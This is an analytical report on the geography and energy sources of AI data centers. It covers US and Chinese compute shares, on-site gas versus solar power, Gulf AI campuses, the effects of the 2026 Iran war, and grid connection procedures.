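About 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate comes from customs records and includes the chips that China makes for itself. The other 18% has gone to Europe, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

Epoch AI had estimated that the United States held about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in May 2025 and China 15%. That estimate came from a list of known GPU clusters, so we can't conclude from the two figures for China that its share fell by a third. China's share is hard to measure by any method because smuggled chips may make up about a third of its total computing power.

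Europe has little AI computing, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, projects that it will have about 5% of the world's total in 2031, or 21 GW. The forecast assumes 15% for China and 11% for other countries, which would leave the United States with around 69%. A few planned sites in those other countries total almost 24 GW, more than the forecast for all of Europe.

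The five largest data centers that Epoch AI tracks are all in the United States. The table shows the power available to their computers and their computing capacity in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of work).

| Site | Owner | State | Power for computers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
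| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Only Abilene is in a dry, very sunny region, and its on-site power plant burns gas. Epoch AI's database covers 99 sites, including 15 in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Arizona, Nevada and New Mexico get more sun than any of these states, but none is in the top five.

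The database covers the United States much better than China. In September 2026, its 86 sites accounted for about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Only three of those sites were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on the same data, attributes the small number to how little outsiders can verify about Chinese sites.

Data centers of all kinds show a similar spread across the American Midwest. S&P Global forecasts that their demand for grid power will grow by more than half in Ohio and Iowa in 2026 and more than double in Indiana, compared with 36% growth in Texas. Texas is still expected to add the most of the four, about 3.6 GW, because it started from a much higher level.

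### Two studies of siting

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, forecast where Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will build up to 2030. They collected company reports, policy documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025, searched them for passages about each company's plans, and asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to predict where the company would expand. They then gave each region *i* a likelihood score:

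$$P_i = \frac{S_i R_i}{\sum_j S_j R_j}$$

*R* measures how relevant the passages about a region are, and *S* measures how positive their tone is, from −1 to 1.

In the forecast, North America, Western Europe and the Asia–Pacific region would get more than 90% of the six companies' computing capacity. Fewer than ten states and countries would account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand in 2030. Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland would each need more than 15 terawatt-hours a year, equal to a constant draw of 1.7 GW. Data centers could use almost half of Ireland's generation, but less than a tenth of generation in Texas, Japan or Australia, which have larger and more varied power systems.

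Chen and colleagues conclude that AI data centers cluster where renewable energy is abundant, the grid and fiber networks are good, the climate suits cooling and policy is stable. Their method probably exaggerates the importance of renewables, because it gives higher scores to regions that companies describe positively, and companies write at length about clean power in their sustainability reports regardless of why they chose a site. A region described negatively can score below zero, so the scores aren't true probabilities. The study also leaves out SpaceX, which owns the largest site, and every Chinese company.

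*Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (Ma, 2026) examines how local power supply changes when data centers arrive. It compares the floor area of data centers with new generating capacity in 3,005 American counties from 2010 to 2024. It uses double machine learning, a statistical method that first predicts both quantities from other facts about each county, such as income and population density, and then tests whether the parts those facts don't explain rise and fall together.

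A roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center floor area was associated with about 3 MW more new generating capacity in a year. The estimate fell to 2 MW when Ma limited the influence of extreme cases such as Loudoun County, Virginia. The effect was strongest in the West, at 4.8 MW, and negative in the Northeast. Ma found no clear effect in the Midwest or the South.

If power plants follow data centers, companies may be choosing places for other reasons and expecting the power supply to catch up. Ma goes too far in writing that the result "effectively rules out" existing power supplies as the main driver of siting, because utilities may start building before a data center they know is coming, as Ma acknowledges. Some of the estimates are also hard to believe. One is that a county adds about 1,600 MW of capacity in the third year after its first data center, with a margin of error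 that includes zero, though the average county added only 9 MW a year. The data don't separate gas from solar, and they end before most of today's gigawatt-scale projects began.

### What on-site plants run on

The choices of companies that build their own power plants are a more direct test of solar power's appeal, because these companies can pick their energy source, which companies on the grid usually can't.

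In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas counted 59 American data centers that planned to generate power on-site as of mid-2026. Their combined capacity was about 90 GW, more than a quarter of all planned data center capacity in the country. Only about 2 GW was running, and another 1.2% of the total was under construction. Developers had permits for 36%, and the rest was only announced or in early planning. Thomas heads Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects through permits, regulatory filings and satellite images.

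*The AI boom is making natural gas great again* (Axios, 2026) reports an earlier Cleanview count, from February 2026, which found that nearly 75% of 56 GW of planned equipment would run on natural gas. The equipment due for installation in 2026 and 2027 was "almost entirely gas-powered," even at projects whose press releases emphasized renewables, hydrogen or nuclear power. Most of the remaining capacity, about 14 GW, was apparently planned for later phases, which developers can still change.

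*Behind-the-meter generation forecast* (Haubert, 2026) summarizes a forecast by the energy data company Enverus of the on-site generation that new American industrial facilities will need from 2026 to 2030, in gigawatts by technology. Data centers account for 88% of the forecast demand.

| Source | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gas engines with pistons | 7.1 GW | 22% |
| Small and medium gas turbines | 6.2 GW | 20% |
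| Fuel cells | 4.8 GW | 15% |
| Other gas plants | 11.5 GW | 36% |
| Everything except gas | 2.0 GW | 6% |

Solar and nuclear power together would therefore provide 2 GW at most. Fuel cells count as gas here because they make electricity from gas, though through a chemical reaction instead of burning. Enverus expects piston engines, smaller turbines and fuel cells to be running within 18 to 24 months, while a large combined-cycle plant can take up to 80 months. These smaller units also need less spare capacity. A site with many small engines may need only 10% more capacity than its demand, compared with about 50% more for a site with a few large turbines.

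Estimates of how much on-site power will be built vary much more than estimates of the share that will run on gas. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports a worldwide count by BloombergNEF. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count only binding orders placed with manufacturers.

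| Source | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, March 2026 | 114 GW | Planned on-site gas power worldwide, with almost 90% of projects in the United States |
| Thomas, mid-2026 | 90 GW | Announced on-site power at American data centers |
| Holbrook and colleagues, September 2026 | 75 GW | Binding equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers |
| Haubert, August 2026 | 31.6 GW | Forecast of what new American industrial sites will need by 2030 |

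The last two figures are hard to reconcile unless much of the equipment on order arrives after 2030, goes to other countries or never runs. Holbrook and colleagues report that a resale market is emerging for turbines from failed projects. The smallest figure is probably the best guide to how much capacity will be running by 2030, because so little of what has been announced is under construction.

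The projects going ahead are nonetheless very large. OpenAI is about to start operating an off-grid site in Shackelford County, Texas, where more than 500 gas engines of 4.25 MW each will supply 1.4 GW of computing equipment. Microsoft signed deals for more than 5 GW of on-site power in 2026, including 2.7 GW with Chevron. Google had been the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, according to Holbrook and colleagues, but it is now installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County and 900 MW of fuel cells in Wyoming.

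SpaceX's two Colossus sites accounted for about 1.5 GW of the 2 GW already running in mid-2026. Another of the four working sites is in Virginia, where the local utility told Vantage Data Centers that a grid connection would take many years. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Vantage brought in eight gas turbines, made by Solar Turbines, and has run the site entirely on them since September 2025.

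Most new data centers will still use the grid. Enverus forecasts that on-site generation will serve about 36% of the data center capacity the United States adds by 2030.

### Solar power on paper

Large technology companies buy far more solar power than they use directly. They signed contracts for more than 40 GW of it in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). If all those panels were as productive as the ones in Ember's Las Vegas example, they would generate an average of

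$$40\ \text{GW} \times \frac{4.8\ \text{h}}{24\ \text{h}} = 8\ \text{GW}$$

The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database have a total capacity of 20.4 GW, including cooling, and typically use 60 to 80% of it, or 12 to 16 GW. One year's contracts would therefore match at least half of their annual electricity use.

As at Microsoft's Mount Pleasant site, solar purchases usually match a data center's electricity use only in the company's accounts. The solar farm can be hundreds of miles from the data center, so a company can buy solar power from the desert while keeping its computers in Ohio, and the contracts give it little reason to move them.

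Solar power may become more expensive. A law passed in July 2025 shortened the period in which new solar and wind projects can qualify for federal tax credits. Enverus estimates that contract prices for solar power would have to rise by 49% on average for developers to earn the same returns without the federal investment tax credit.

### Solar power on site

Data centers that physically run on solar power are still small. Crusoe, which is also developing the Abilene campus, has an off-grid solar site with four prefabricated data centers. They were available 99.2% of the time over seven months, with about 41 hours of downtime. Crusoe is expanding the site to 24 data centers.

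Reinhardt said operators would demand this kind of evidence, and the site's reliability slightly exceeds the 99% that Newkirk and colleagues required in their models. But seven months covers only part of a year's weather, so the site may not yet have had its longest dark spell.

Google is trying a bigger version with the developer Intersect. They are working on energy parks, where new power plants and data centers share a location. One campus near Haskell, Texas, will have batteries on site, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). S&P Global finds that data centers in general are installing more batteries. Batteries can charge from gas plants or the grid as well as from solar panels, so having them doesn't by itself make a data center solar-powered.

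Google chose gas turbines for its large off-grid site in Armstrong County, which is also in a sunny part of Texas. The company has plenty of money, access to solar developers and a long record of buying clean power, so its choice suggests that it did not expect solar to provide enough power soon enough. The other large off-grid projects that Holbrook and colleagues describe in detail also use gas engines, gas turbines or fuel cells.

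### Sunny countries outside the United States and the Gulf

Australia has some of the best sunlight in the world, but the Australian company Firmus is building one of the country's first large AI projects, Southgate, in the cloudier south, in Melbourne and Tasmania. The Melbourne site has 18,400 Nvidia GB300 chips and 41 MW of power for computers, according to Epoch AI data reproduced by Globaia (2026). That is about 3% of the power at Colossus 2. The cloud company CoreWeave has almost the same amount, 42 MW, at a site in Norway, which gets much less sun.

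In October 2025, Google announced a $15 billion AI hub in India that would eventually reach gigawatt scale. It chose Visakhapatnam, a port where it also plans to land new undersea cables, instead of the deserts of Rajasthan, where India has built some of its largest solar farms. Malaysia's two large sites in Epoch AI's database are both in Johor. Johor is hot but often cloudy, and it is just across the water from Singapore, an established data center market with little spare land.

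Chile and North Africa have deserts at least as sunny as Nevada's, but Chen and colleagues forecast that Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and other regions will together have less than 10% of the six companies' capacity. The forecast is based on what companies and governments have already said, so it could miss a country where negotiations are at an early stage. But a gigawatt-scale project takes years to plan and build, so a country that companies have hardly mentioned is unlikely to have a large share by 2030.

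### China's western hubs

China's government has steered data centers inland. Its Eastern Data, Western Computing policy, launched in 2022, promotes computing hubs in regions such as Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and electricity cost less than on the east coast. The first three are sunny, while Guizhou is one of China's cloudiest provinces but has hydropower, coal and a mild climate.

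The Chinese company Huawei has built one of the largest inland sites at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first AI building was running by June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. By August 2026 the site had 170 MW of power for computers, and Epoch AI expects it to have 351 MW in early 2028.

Horinger has the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2 uses about seven times as much power but has about eighteen times as much computing capacity, because its chips are more efficient:

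| Site | Main chips | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | Nvidia | 1,180 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei Ascend | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, Hebei | Nvidia H20 | 190 |

The Zhangbei site, northwest of Beijing, uses a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export controls. If customers paid the same for computing everywhere, a megawatt at Horinger would earn about 40% as much as one at Colossus 2. If electricity prices were also the same, power would take up about two and a half times as large a share of revenue at Horinger as at Colossus 2. Cheap electricity should therefore attract Chinese AI companies more strongly than American ones, at least until the Chinese companies can get better chips.

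Even so, Horinger is weak evidence that sunshine attracts AI data centers. Inner Mongolia also has strong winds, some of China's largest coal mines, and long, cold winters that make cooling cheaper. The government also chose it as a hub, and Chinese companies have good reasons to build where the government wants them to.

### Does sunshine predict location?

Ma's review of earlier research ranks available power and grid capacity first among the things developers look for, followed closely by fiber-optic connections. Cool weather, a low risk of natural disasters, water, tax incentives, quick permits and cheap land also matter. Developers look for renewable energy too, but a company with a grid connection can buy it by contract.

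Developers have chosen off-grid sites for gas and permits rather than sunlight, even though sites that don't need a strong grid nearby should be freer to go where it is sunny. Five states have 83% of the on-site capacity that Thomas counted, and Thomas attributes their lead to nearby gas production and rules that let developers build quickly. Texas has the most announced capacity, while Ohio has the most under construction, with 736 MW of gas power for data centers belonging to Meta and the developer EdgeConneX.

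It is hard to tell whether developers choose Texas for its sunlight, because the western part of the state, which is very sunny, also has abundant gas, cheap land and few regulatory obstacles. A developer who builds there on gas today could add solar panels later, so some sites may become partly solar even though nobody chose them for their sunlight. The choice of Ohio is easier to interpret because its climate gives developers no particular reason to build there.

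Permits can matter a great deal, even over a very short distance. The Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border, and SpaceX's AI business put the data center's power plant on the Mississippi side. Holbrook and colleagues explain that Mississippi let the turbines run for up to 12 months as temporary equipment without an air permit. In March 2026, the state's permit board approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and 1.2 GW of capacity. Opponents are challenging the temporary exemption in federal court.

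Solar power had a better chance in New Mexico, one of the sunniest states in the country. OpenAI and Oracle's Project Jupiter there was going to run on a 2.45 GW gas plant, but the project had trouble with permits for the plant, and in 2026 the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied it. Yet the developers switched to fuel cells, which pollute less than turbines but still need gas.

The project's size helps explain why. Powering its 1.3 GW of computing equipment, even without counting cooling, would require nearly 8 GW of panels and 22 GWh of batteries at the ratios Ember calculated for Las Vegas. The panels alone would cover about 33,000 acres at the density Newkirk and colleagues assume. A developer who has already planned a compact gas-powered campus can't easily find that much land next to it, so developers have to decide to use solar before they choose a site.

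The need for local consent could still push developers toward solar power. Community opposition has blocked or delayed tens of billions of dollars' worth of data centers, according to research that Ma reviews, and pollution from generators is one of the complaints. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius is struggling to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Seven of the nine deliveries of computing capacity in its $17.4 billion contract with Microsoft depend on that plant. Solar panels don't need an air permit, but they take up far more land than a gas plant, and converting farmland is another common complaint.

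Thomas estimates that American data centers could have 5 to 13 GW of on-site power by the end of 2027, depending largely on how many projects run into such delays. If most of them do, gas will lose some of its speed advantage, and developers who already control large areas of sunny land will have a stronger case for solar. But Nebius, like Project Jupiter, responded to its permit trouble by turning to fuel cells.

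## Whether oil and gas states gain or lose from AI

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar earn much of their income from oil and gas. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that together they plan 8 to 10 GW of AI data centers. They can probably profit more from AI through quick approvals and investment than through cheap fuel. The 2026 Iran war made their data centers riskier and more expensive, though it has not stopped the largest project.

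### Gas, sunshine, permits and money

The Gulf states offer developers cheap gas power, strong sunshine, fast approval and capital. Cheap solar equipment competes most directly with the gas. Soliman calls Gulf energy the cheapest and most abundant in the world, but Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael of the research group GovAI, who finds that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Both could be right if Soliman means the cost of producing fuel and Michael means the price customers pay. In either case, gas gives Abu Dhabi little advantage over Texas. Its advantage over countries that import gas is larger, but those countries will need less gas as panels and batteries get cheaper.

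Cheaper panels make sunshine more useful, but sunny places aren't scarce. By Ember's figures, moving a solar-powered site from Las Vegas to Muscat would raise the share of its electricity demand that solar meets by only two percentage points, which is too little for many companies to move overseas.

Cheap solar panels do not speed up project approval. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that officials in the UAE can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. An American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. Because solar farms need so much land, a government that can assign desert quickly may have a bigger advantage with solar than with gas.

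Solar also makes capital more valuable, because the owner pays for decades of electricity upfront. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, according to Epoch AI. As solar gets cheaper, AI companies should therefore care less about the Gulf's fuel and more about its money and quick decisions.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a plan for 5 GW of AI data centers on a 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus, and American companies will help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are partners in the project.

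The two governments reserve the computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, and they plan to strengthen checks on who uses it. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE will therefore host computers that need American export licenses and serve mainly American companies.

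Nuclear, solar and gas plants are supposed to power the campus. At full capacity, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the campus drew a constant 5 GW, that share would imply that the country's current demand averages about 20 GW.

The campus has no room for its own solar farm. The UAE's Al Dhafra project is meant to supply a steady 1 GW from 5.2 GW of panels, which would cover about 34 square miles at the density Newkirk and colleagues assume. Solar power would have to reach the campus through transmission lines, so the UAE's grid would matter even if solar supplied most of its energy.

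### A gigawatt of solar power, day and night

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, began building the $6.1 billion Al Dhafra solar and battery plant with the local utility EWEC in October 2025 and expects it to start operating in 2027. By July 2026, Masdar had secured $5.1 billion from 13 banks and put in $1 billion itself, according to Norman (2026), in *Masdar reaches financial close on 'round-the-clock' hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS*. Norman thinks the plant will probably supply AI data centers, because executives at Masdar and EWEC have linked it to the country's AI plans. But as of July, nobody had announced a contract to sell its power to an AI data center, so it does not yet count as solar-powered AI.

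The price is nonetheless useful evidence. At $6.10 per watt of steady power, Al Dhafra costs more than the $4 that Handmer estimated and less than Vernon's $7. If Masdar paid for the plant over 25 years at 7% interest, it would pay 8.58% of the cost each year, and the electricity would cost about

$$\frac{\$6.1\ \text{billion} \times 0.0858}{8.76\ \text{million MWh}} \approx \$60\ \text{per MWh}$$

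This figure leaves out maintenance and assumes the plant delivers 1 GW every hour. Even so, it is far below the $175 to $270 that a developer would probably pay for steady solar power in West Texas. Strong sun explains part of the difference, but Masdar can also buy Chinese batteries without paying American tariffs.

At $60 a megawatt-hour, solar power could help a gas exporter as well as compete with it. An efficient gas plant burns about 7 million British thermal units (BTU) of gas to make a megawatt-hour. European gas cost a little over $10 per million BTU before the war, judging from figures that Epoch AI cites, so that gas would have sold for about $70 in Europe, before subtracting the cost of liquefying and shipping it. A country with spare export capacity might therefore do about as well by running its data centers on solar power and selling the gas as by burning the gas to power them.

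Al Dhafra also supports the claim that companies can build large solar systems quickly. If it opens on schedule, construction will have taken 15 to 26 months, close to the two years that Baranko and colleagues expected for an American site. But Masdar started work nine months before completing the financing, a risk that a state-owned company can take more easily than most private developers.

BYD and Sungrow are supplying the batteries, though Masdar had first chosen CATL. All three companies are Chinese, so the UAE's promise to cut ties with China evidently does not cover energy equipment.

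Masdar has also completed a $950 million solar and battery project in the United States and wants to own up to 25 GW there by 2030, according to The National's *Masdar completes $950m solar and battery storage project in US* (2026), which links the expansion partly to demand from data centers. If Masdar succeeds, Abu Dhabi will earn money from AI's demand for electricity even when companies build the computers in Texas.

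### Saudi Arabia

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Soliman gives its target as 1.9 GW by 2030, with more to follow. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), an article in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, reports that Humain plans more than 6 GW in total and considers itself on schedule despite the war.

Nvidia agreed to supply Humain with up to 600,000 GPUs, and Amazon committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub in Riyadh, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. If the GPUs used as much power as the ones in Abilene, they would need at least 1.2 GW, which fits the 2030 target.

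Paying for the full 6 GW would be much harder, because it would cost about $180 billion at Stargate UAE's price. In September 2026 Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, enough for about 80 MW. Even a rich oil state may need outside investors to build at this scale.

### Strikes on data centers

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted banking and payments, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Reuters reported that Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

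Amazon's sites were ordinary cloud data centers, but Iran also threatened AI sites. In April its armed forces published a video with a map that supposedly showed the location of Stargate UAE. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

The Gulf's partnership with American companies may have made its data centers more attractive targets. CSIS reports that Amazon's infrastructure was processing targeting data for the American military while it also ran Gulf banking services. Iran published a list of 29 technology sites it considered legitimate targets, including facilities owned by Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle. According to CSIS, officials in the region now ask whether alignment with Washington protected them or made them a target. The UAE cannot easily reduce this risk by choosing other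 partners, because it needs American chips.

Undersea cables are another weakness. The cables between Gulf data centers and customers in Africa and Asia pass through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. In 2024, damage to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. A data center with its own solar farm would still lose its connection to many customers if enough cables failed.

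Soliman is optimistic about defending the sites. By May 6 Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and about 93% of the missiles and 95% of the drones had failed to hit anything. These are impressive rates for a whole country's defenses, but a data center can be badly damaged by very few hits. If each drone independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* drones does so is

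$$P = 1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

For 14 drones, this is slightly more than half. Extra defenses around the campus should improve the odds, and a single drone probably wouldn't disable all of it, but the owners and their insurers still have to plan for some damage.

### What the risk costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used their financial model to estimate how the war might affect a 100 MW data center in the UAE. They call the results highly uncertain. The last row compares the data center's life cycle value with that of a similar site in the United States.

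| | No war | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra delay | none | 6 months | 1 year |
| Rise in construction costs, excluding computers | none | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital spending | none | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 3.5% higher | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

The UAE ranks first among the ten countries in the model, but a short war would put it slightly behind the United States, and a long one would drop it to sixth. The long war would remove about $1.1 billion of value. A one-year delay costs the American site $543 million, so roughly half of the loss must come from insurance and construction costs. Speed therefore matters less here than in the model's other results.

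Insurance could cost even more than it does in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. That 5% rate is five times the one in their long-war case, but it may not last, and an owner might insure only part of a site.

War risk could easily cost a company more than it saved by moving to a place with cheap solar power. For a $30 billion site like Stargate UAE, a 1% premium for that risk would cost $300 million a year. If the site used a constant 1 GW, that would add $34 per megawatt-hour, more than half the estimated cost of power from Al Dhafra. A 5% premium would add about $170 per megawatt-hour.

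Gulf governments can reduce this problem by taking on the risk themselves. Soliman explains that they provide the capital for many of these projects, so the American companies have less to lose. Any losses would fall mainly on the Gulf states' funds.

### A campus in several places

By September 2026 the UAE was quietly changing its plans, six people told Reuters. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and underground buildings. They might put the computers that hold the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and northeast. Reuters could not establish how close the plan was to completion or how much the changes would cost.

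G42 replied that work on the campus was going as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience. This is consistent with the sources, who also expected the first phase to continue at the original site with some extra protection.

Spreading the data centers out, as Soliman had recommended in May, would limit how much computing one attack could destroy. But the UAE would then have to defend more places and run power lines to each, and it could lose some of the speed that attracted companies.

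Construction of the first phase has continued. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that Khazna, a G42 company, has finished the first two buildings, which will hold 200 MW of computing. Khazna is now commissioning the facility and preparing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. The buildings took about 19 months from the ceremony in May 2025. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate for the UAE is 22 months from approval to first operation, with no allowance for the war. If the chips are running by March 2027, the war will have delayed this part of the project little or not at all. But 200 MW is only 4% of the planned campus. The war is more likely to delay the 4 GW planned after Stargate UAE, because the government may not yet have decided where to put it.

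### How much AI the Gulf could host

Soliman argues that the war has not changed the reasons to build in the Gulf, which are state investors willing to wait for returns, abundant energy, and a location near the Mediterranean, East Africa and South Asia. Soliman points to Taiwan, where decades of threats from China have not driven away the chip industry.

The argument about capital is the strongest of these. Gulf governments see AI as part of their future after oil, and they can wait longer than most investors for a return. The Canadian investment company Brookfield has confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund will go ahead.

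Location matters less than Soliman suggests. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American East Coast. The difference is less than a fifth of a second, too little to matter for most AI answers. The comparison with Taiwan is also weak, because customers have few places outside Taiwan to buy the most advanced chips but can rent computing in many countries.

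Epoch AI doubts that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers, even without the war. The Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's GDP, and they have much smaller workforces and power systems than the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia.

These views are compatible. Europe 2031's forecast implies a world total of about 420 GW of AI computing in 2031. If the Gulf states completed all 8 to 10 GW of their current plans by then, they would have about 2% of it. They could carry out their plans despite the war and transform their own economies while hardly changing where most of the world's AI runs.

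Gulf money could matter more than Gulf data centers. Epoch AI cites reports of up to $300 billion in Gulf investments in AI. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that the Middle East could provide "$100B or more." But Gulf investment in AI is only tens of billions of dollars a year, while total spending on AI infrastructure may soon exceed $1 trillion a year. Losing Gulf investors could hurt a company that was counting on them without stopping the industry.

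The war threatens this money because much of it comes from oil and gas. Goldman Sachs projected that a long conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14%, the UAE's by about 5% and Saudi Arabia's by about 3%, according to CSIS. The UAE and Saudi Arabia said in March that they would not change their investment strategies. Unlike Kuwait and Qatar, they can send some oil through pipelines that bypass Hormuz.

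### Was this fuel leverage?

Before the war, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas went through the Strait of Hormuz. By early April, with the strait mostly closed, gas prices had risen about 70% in Europe and Asia but had hardly changed in the United States. Epoch AI explains that American export terminals were already at capacity before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid more gas away from American customers.

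Iran's leverage from the closure came from controlling the route its neighbors use to ship fuel, and reopening the strait became part of a two-week ceasefire agreed on April 8. The closure hurt the Gulf exporters, since high prices are little help to a country that can't ship its fuel. According to CSIS, it cut the amount of oil that four of them could export by about 6.7 million barrels a day, and Iranian strikes stopped LNG production at Ras Laffan in Qatar.

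There is little sign that the fuel shock changed what AI companies did. The UAE reconsidered its campus because of missiles and drones. Most AI data centers are in the United States, where gas remained cheap, and existing sites elsewhere earn enough to keep running when electricity gets more expensive.

A gas shortage would threaten Taiwan's chip production more than high gas prices would. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas. But TSMC, the company that makes the chips, spent only about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. Taiwan's government has obtained assurances of supply from a "major" LNG-producing country that it did not name. If fuel suppliers have leverage over AI, it is more likely to belong to one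 that can still deliver during a crisis.

The Gulf states might hope to use computing for leverage, as they once used oil. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share of the world's computing could be enough if its host could credibly threaten to take it offline. CSIS is more doubtful, because computing depends on chips and software as well as energy and buildings, so no host controls the whole supply. The Gulf states have perhaps 2% of the world's computing and still need American chips, so they would probably lose more from an embargo than their customers would.

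### American gas producers

The war helped some American gas companies. Exporters could sell any LNG they had not already promised at a fixed price for much more in Europe or Asia. But full terminals limited how much they could ship, and producers who sold their gas in the United States gained little because prices there stayed the same.

AI gives American producers a more lasting source of demand, although the fuel brings in less money than the rush to build gas plants suggests. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of gas costs a 100 MW site $20 million, which implies an original gas bill of about $20 million for roughly a year on gas turbines before the site connects to the grid. By the same reasoning, the turbines cost about $168 million, more than eight times as much as the fuel.

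Enverus expects American industrial sites, mostly data centers, to need nearly 30 GW of on-site gas power by 2030. If fuel costs $20 million a year for each 100 MW, gas producers would receive about $6 billion a year. Site owners would spend about $50 billion on generating equipment if all of it cost as much per megawatt as the turbines in the Carnegie model. Gas producers therefore gain from AI, but equipment makers gain far more in the early years.

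The war could eventually make American gas less attractive to data centers. High prices abroad encourage companies to build more export terminals, and once those open, foreign buyers will compete more directly for American gas. A later crisis in the Gulf could raise gas prices in Texas too, which would strengthen the case for adding solar panels to gas-powered sites there.

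## Whether grid operators lose their hold

Foreign fuel exporters have little power over an American data center that burns local gas. But most developers still want a grid connection, and the organizations that grant one can keep them waiting for years. Cheap batteries might let developers skip that wait or bargain for a shorter one.

### Where the leverage comes from

A local utility owns the wires that reach a site. In much of the United States, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the power market for many utilities. PJM Interconnection, the largest, covers all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate transmission, while state regulators oversee utilities' service to customers.

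A connection request usually goes through these steps:

1. The developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when. It normally pays a deposit and shows that it controls the land.
2. Engineers simulate the network with the new load, including hours of high demand when a major line or power plant has failed.
3. The utility and grid operator list the lines, substations and transformers they would have to add, and work out how much the developer must pay.
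4. The developer signs an agreement that covers those payments, its electricity rates and the conditions under which the utility may cut its supply.
5. The utility orders the equipment and builds the upgrades.
6. The utility tests the connection and switches it on, often in stages.

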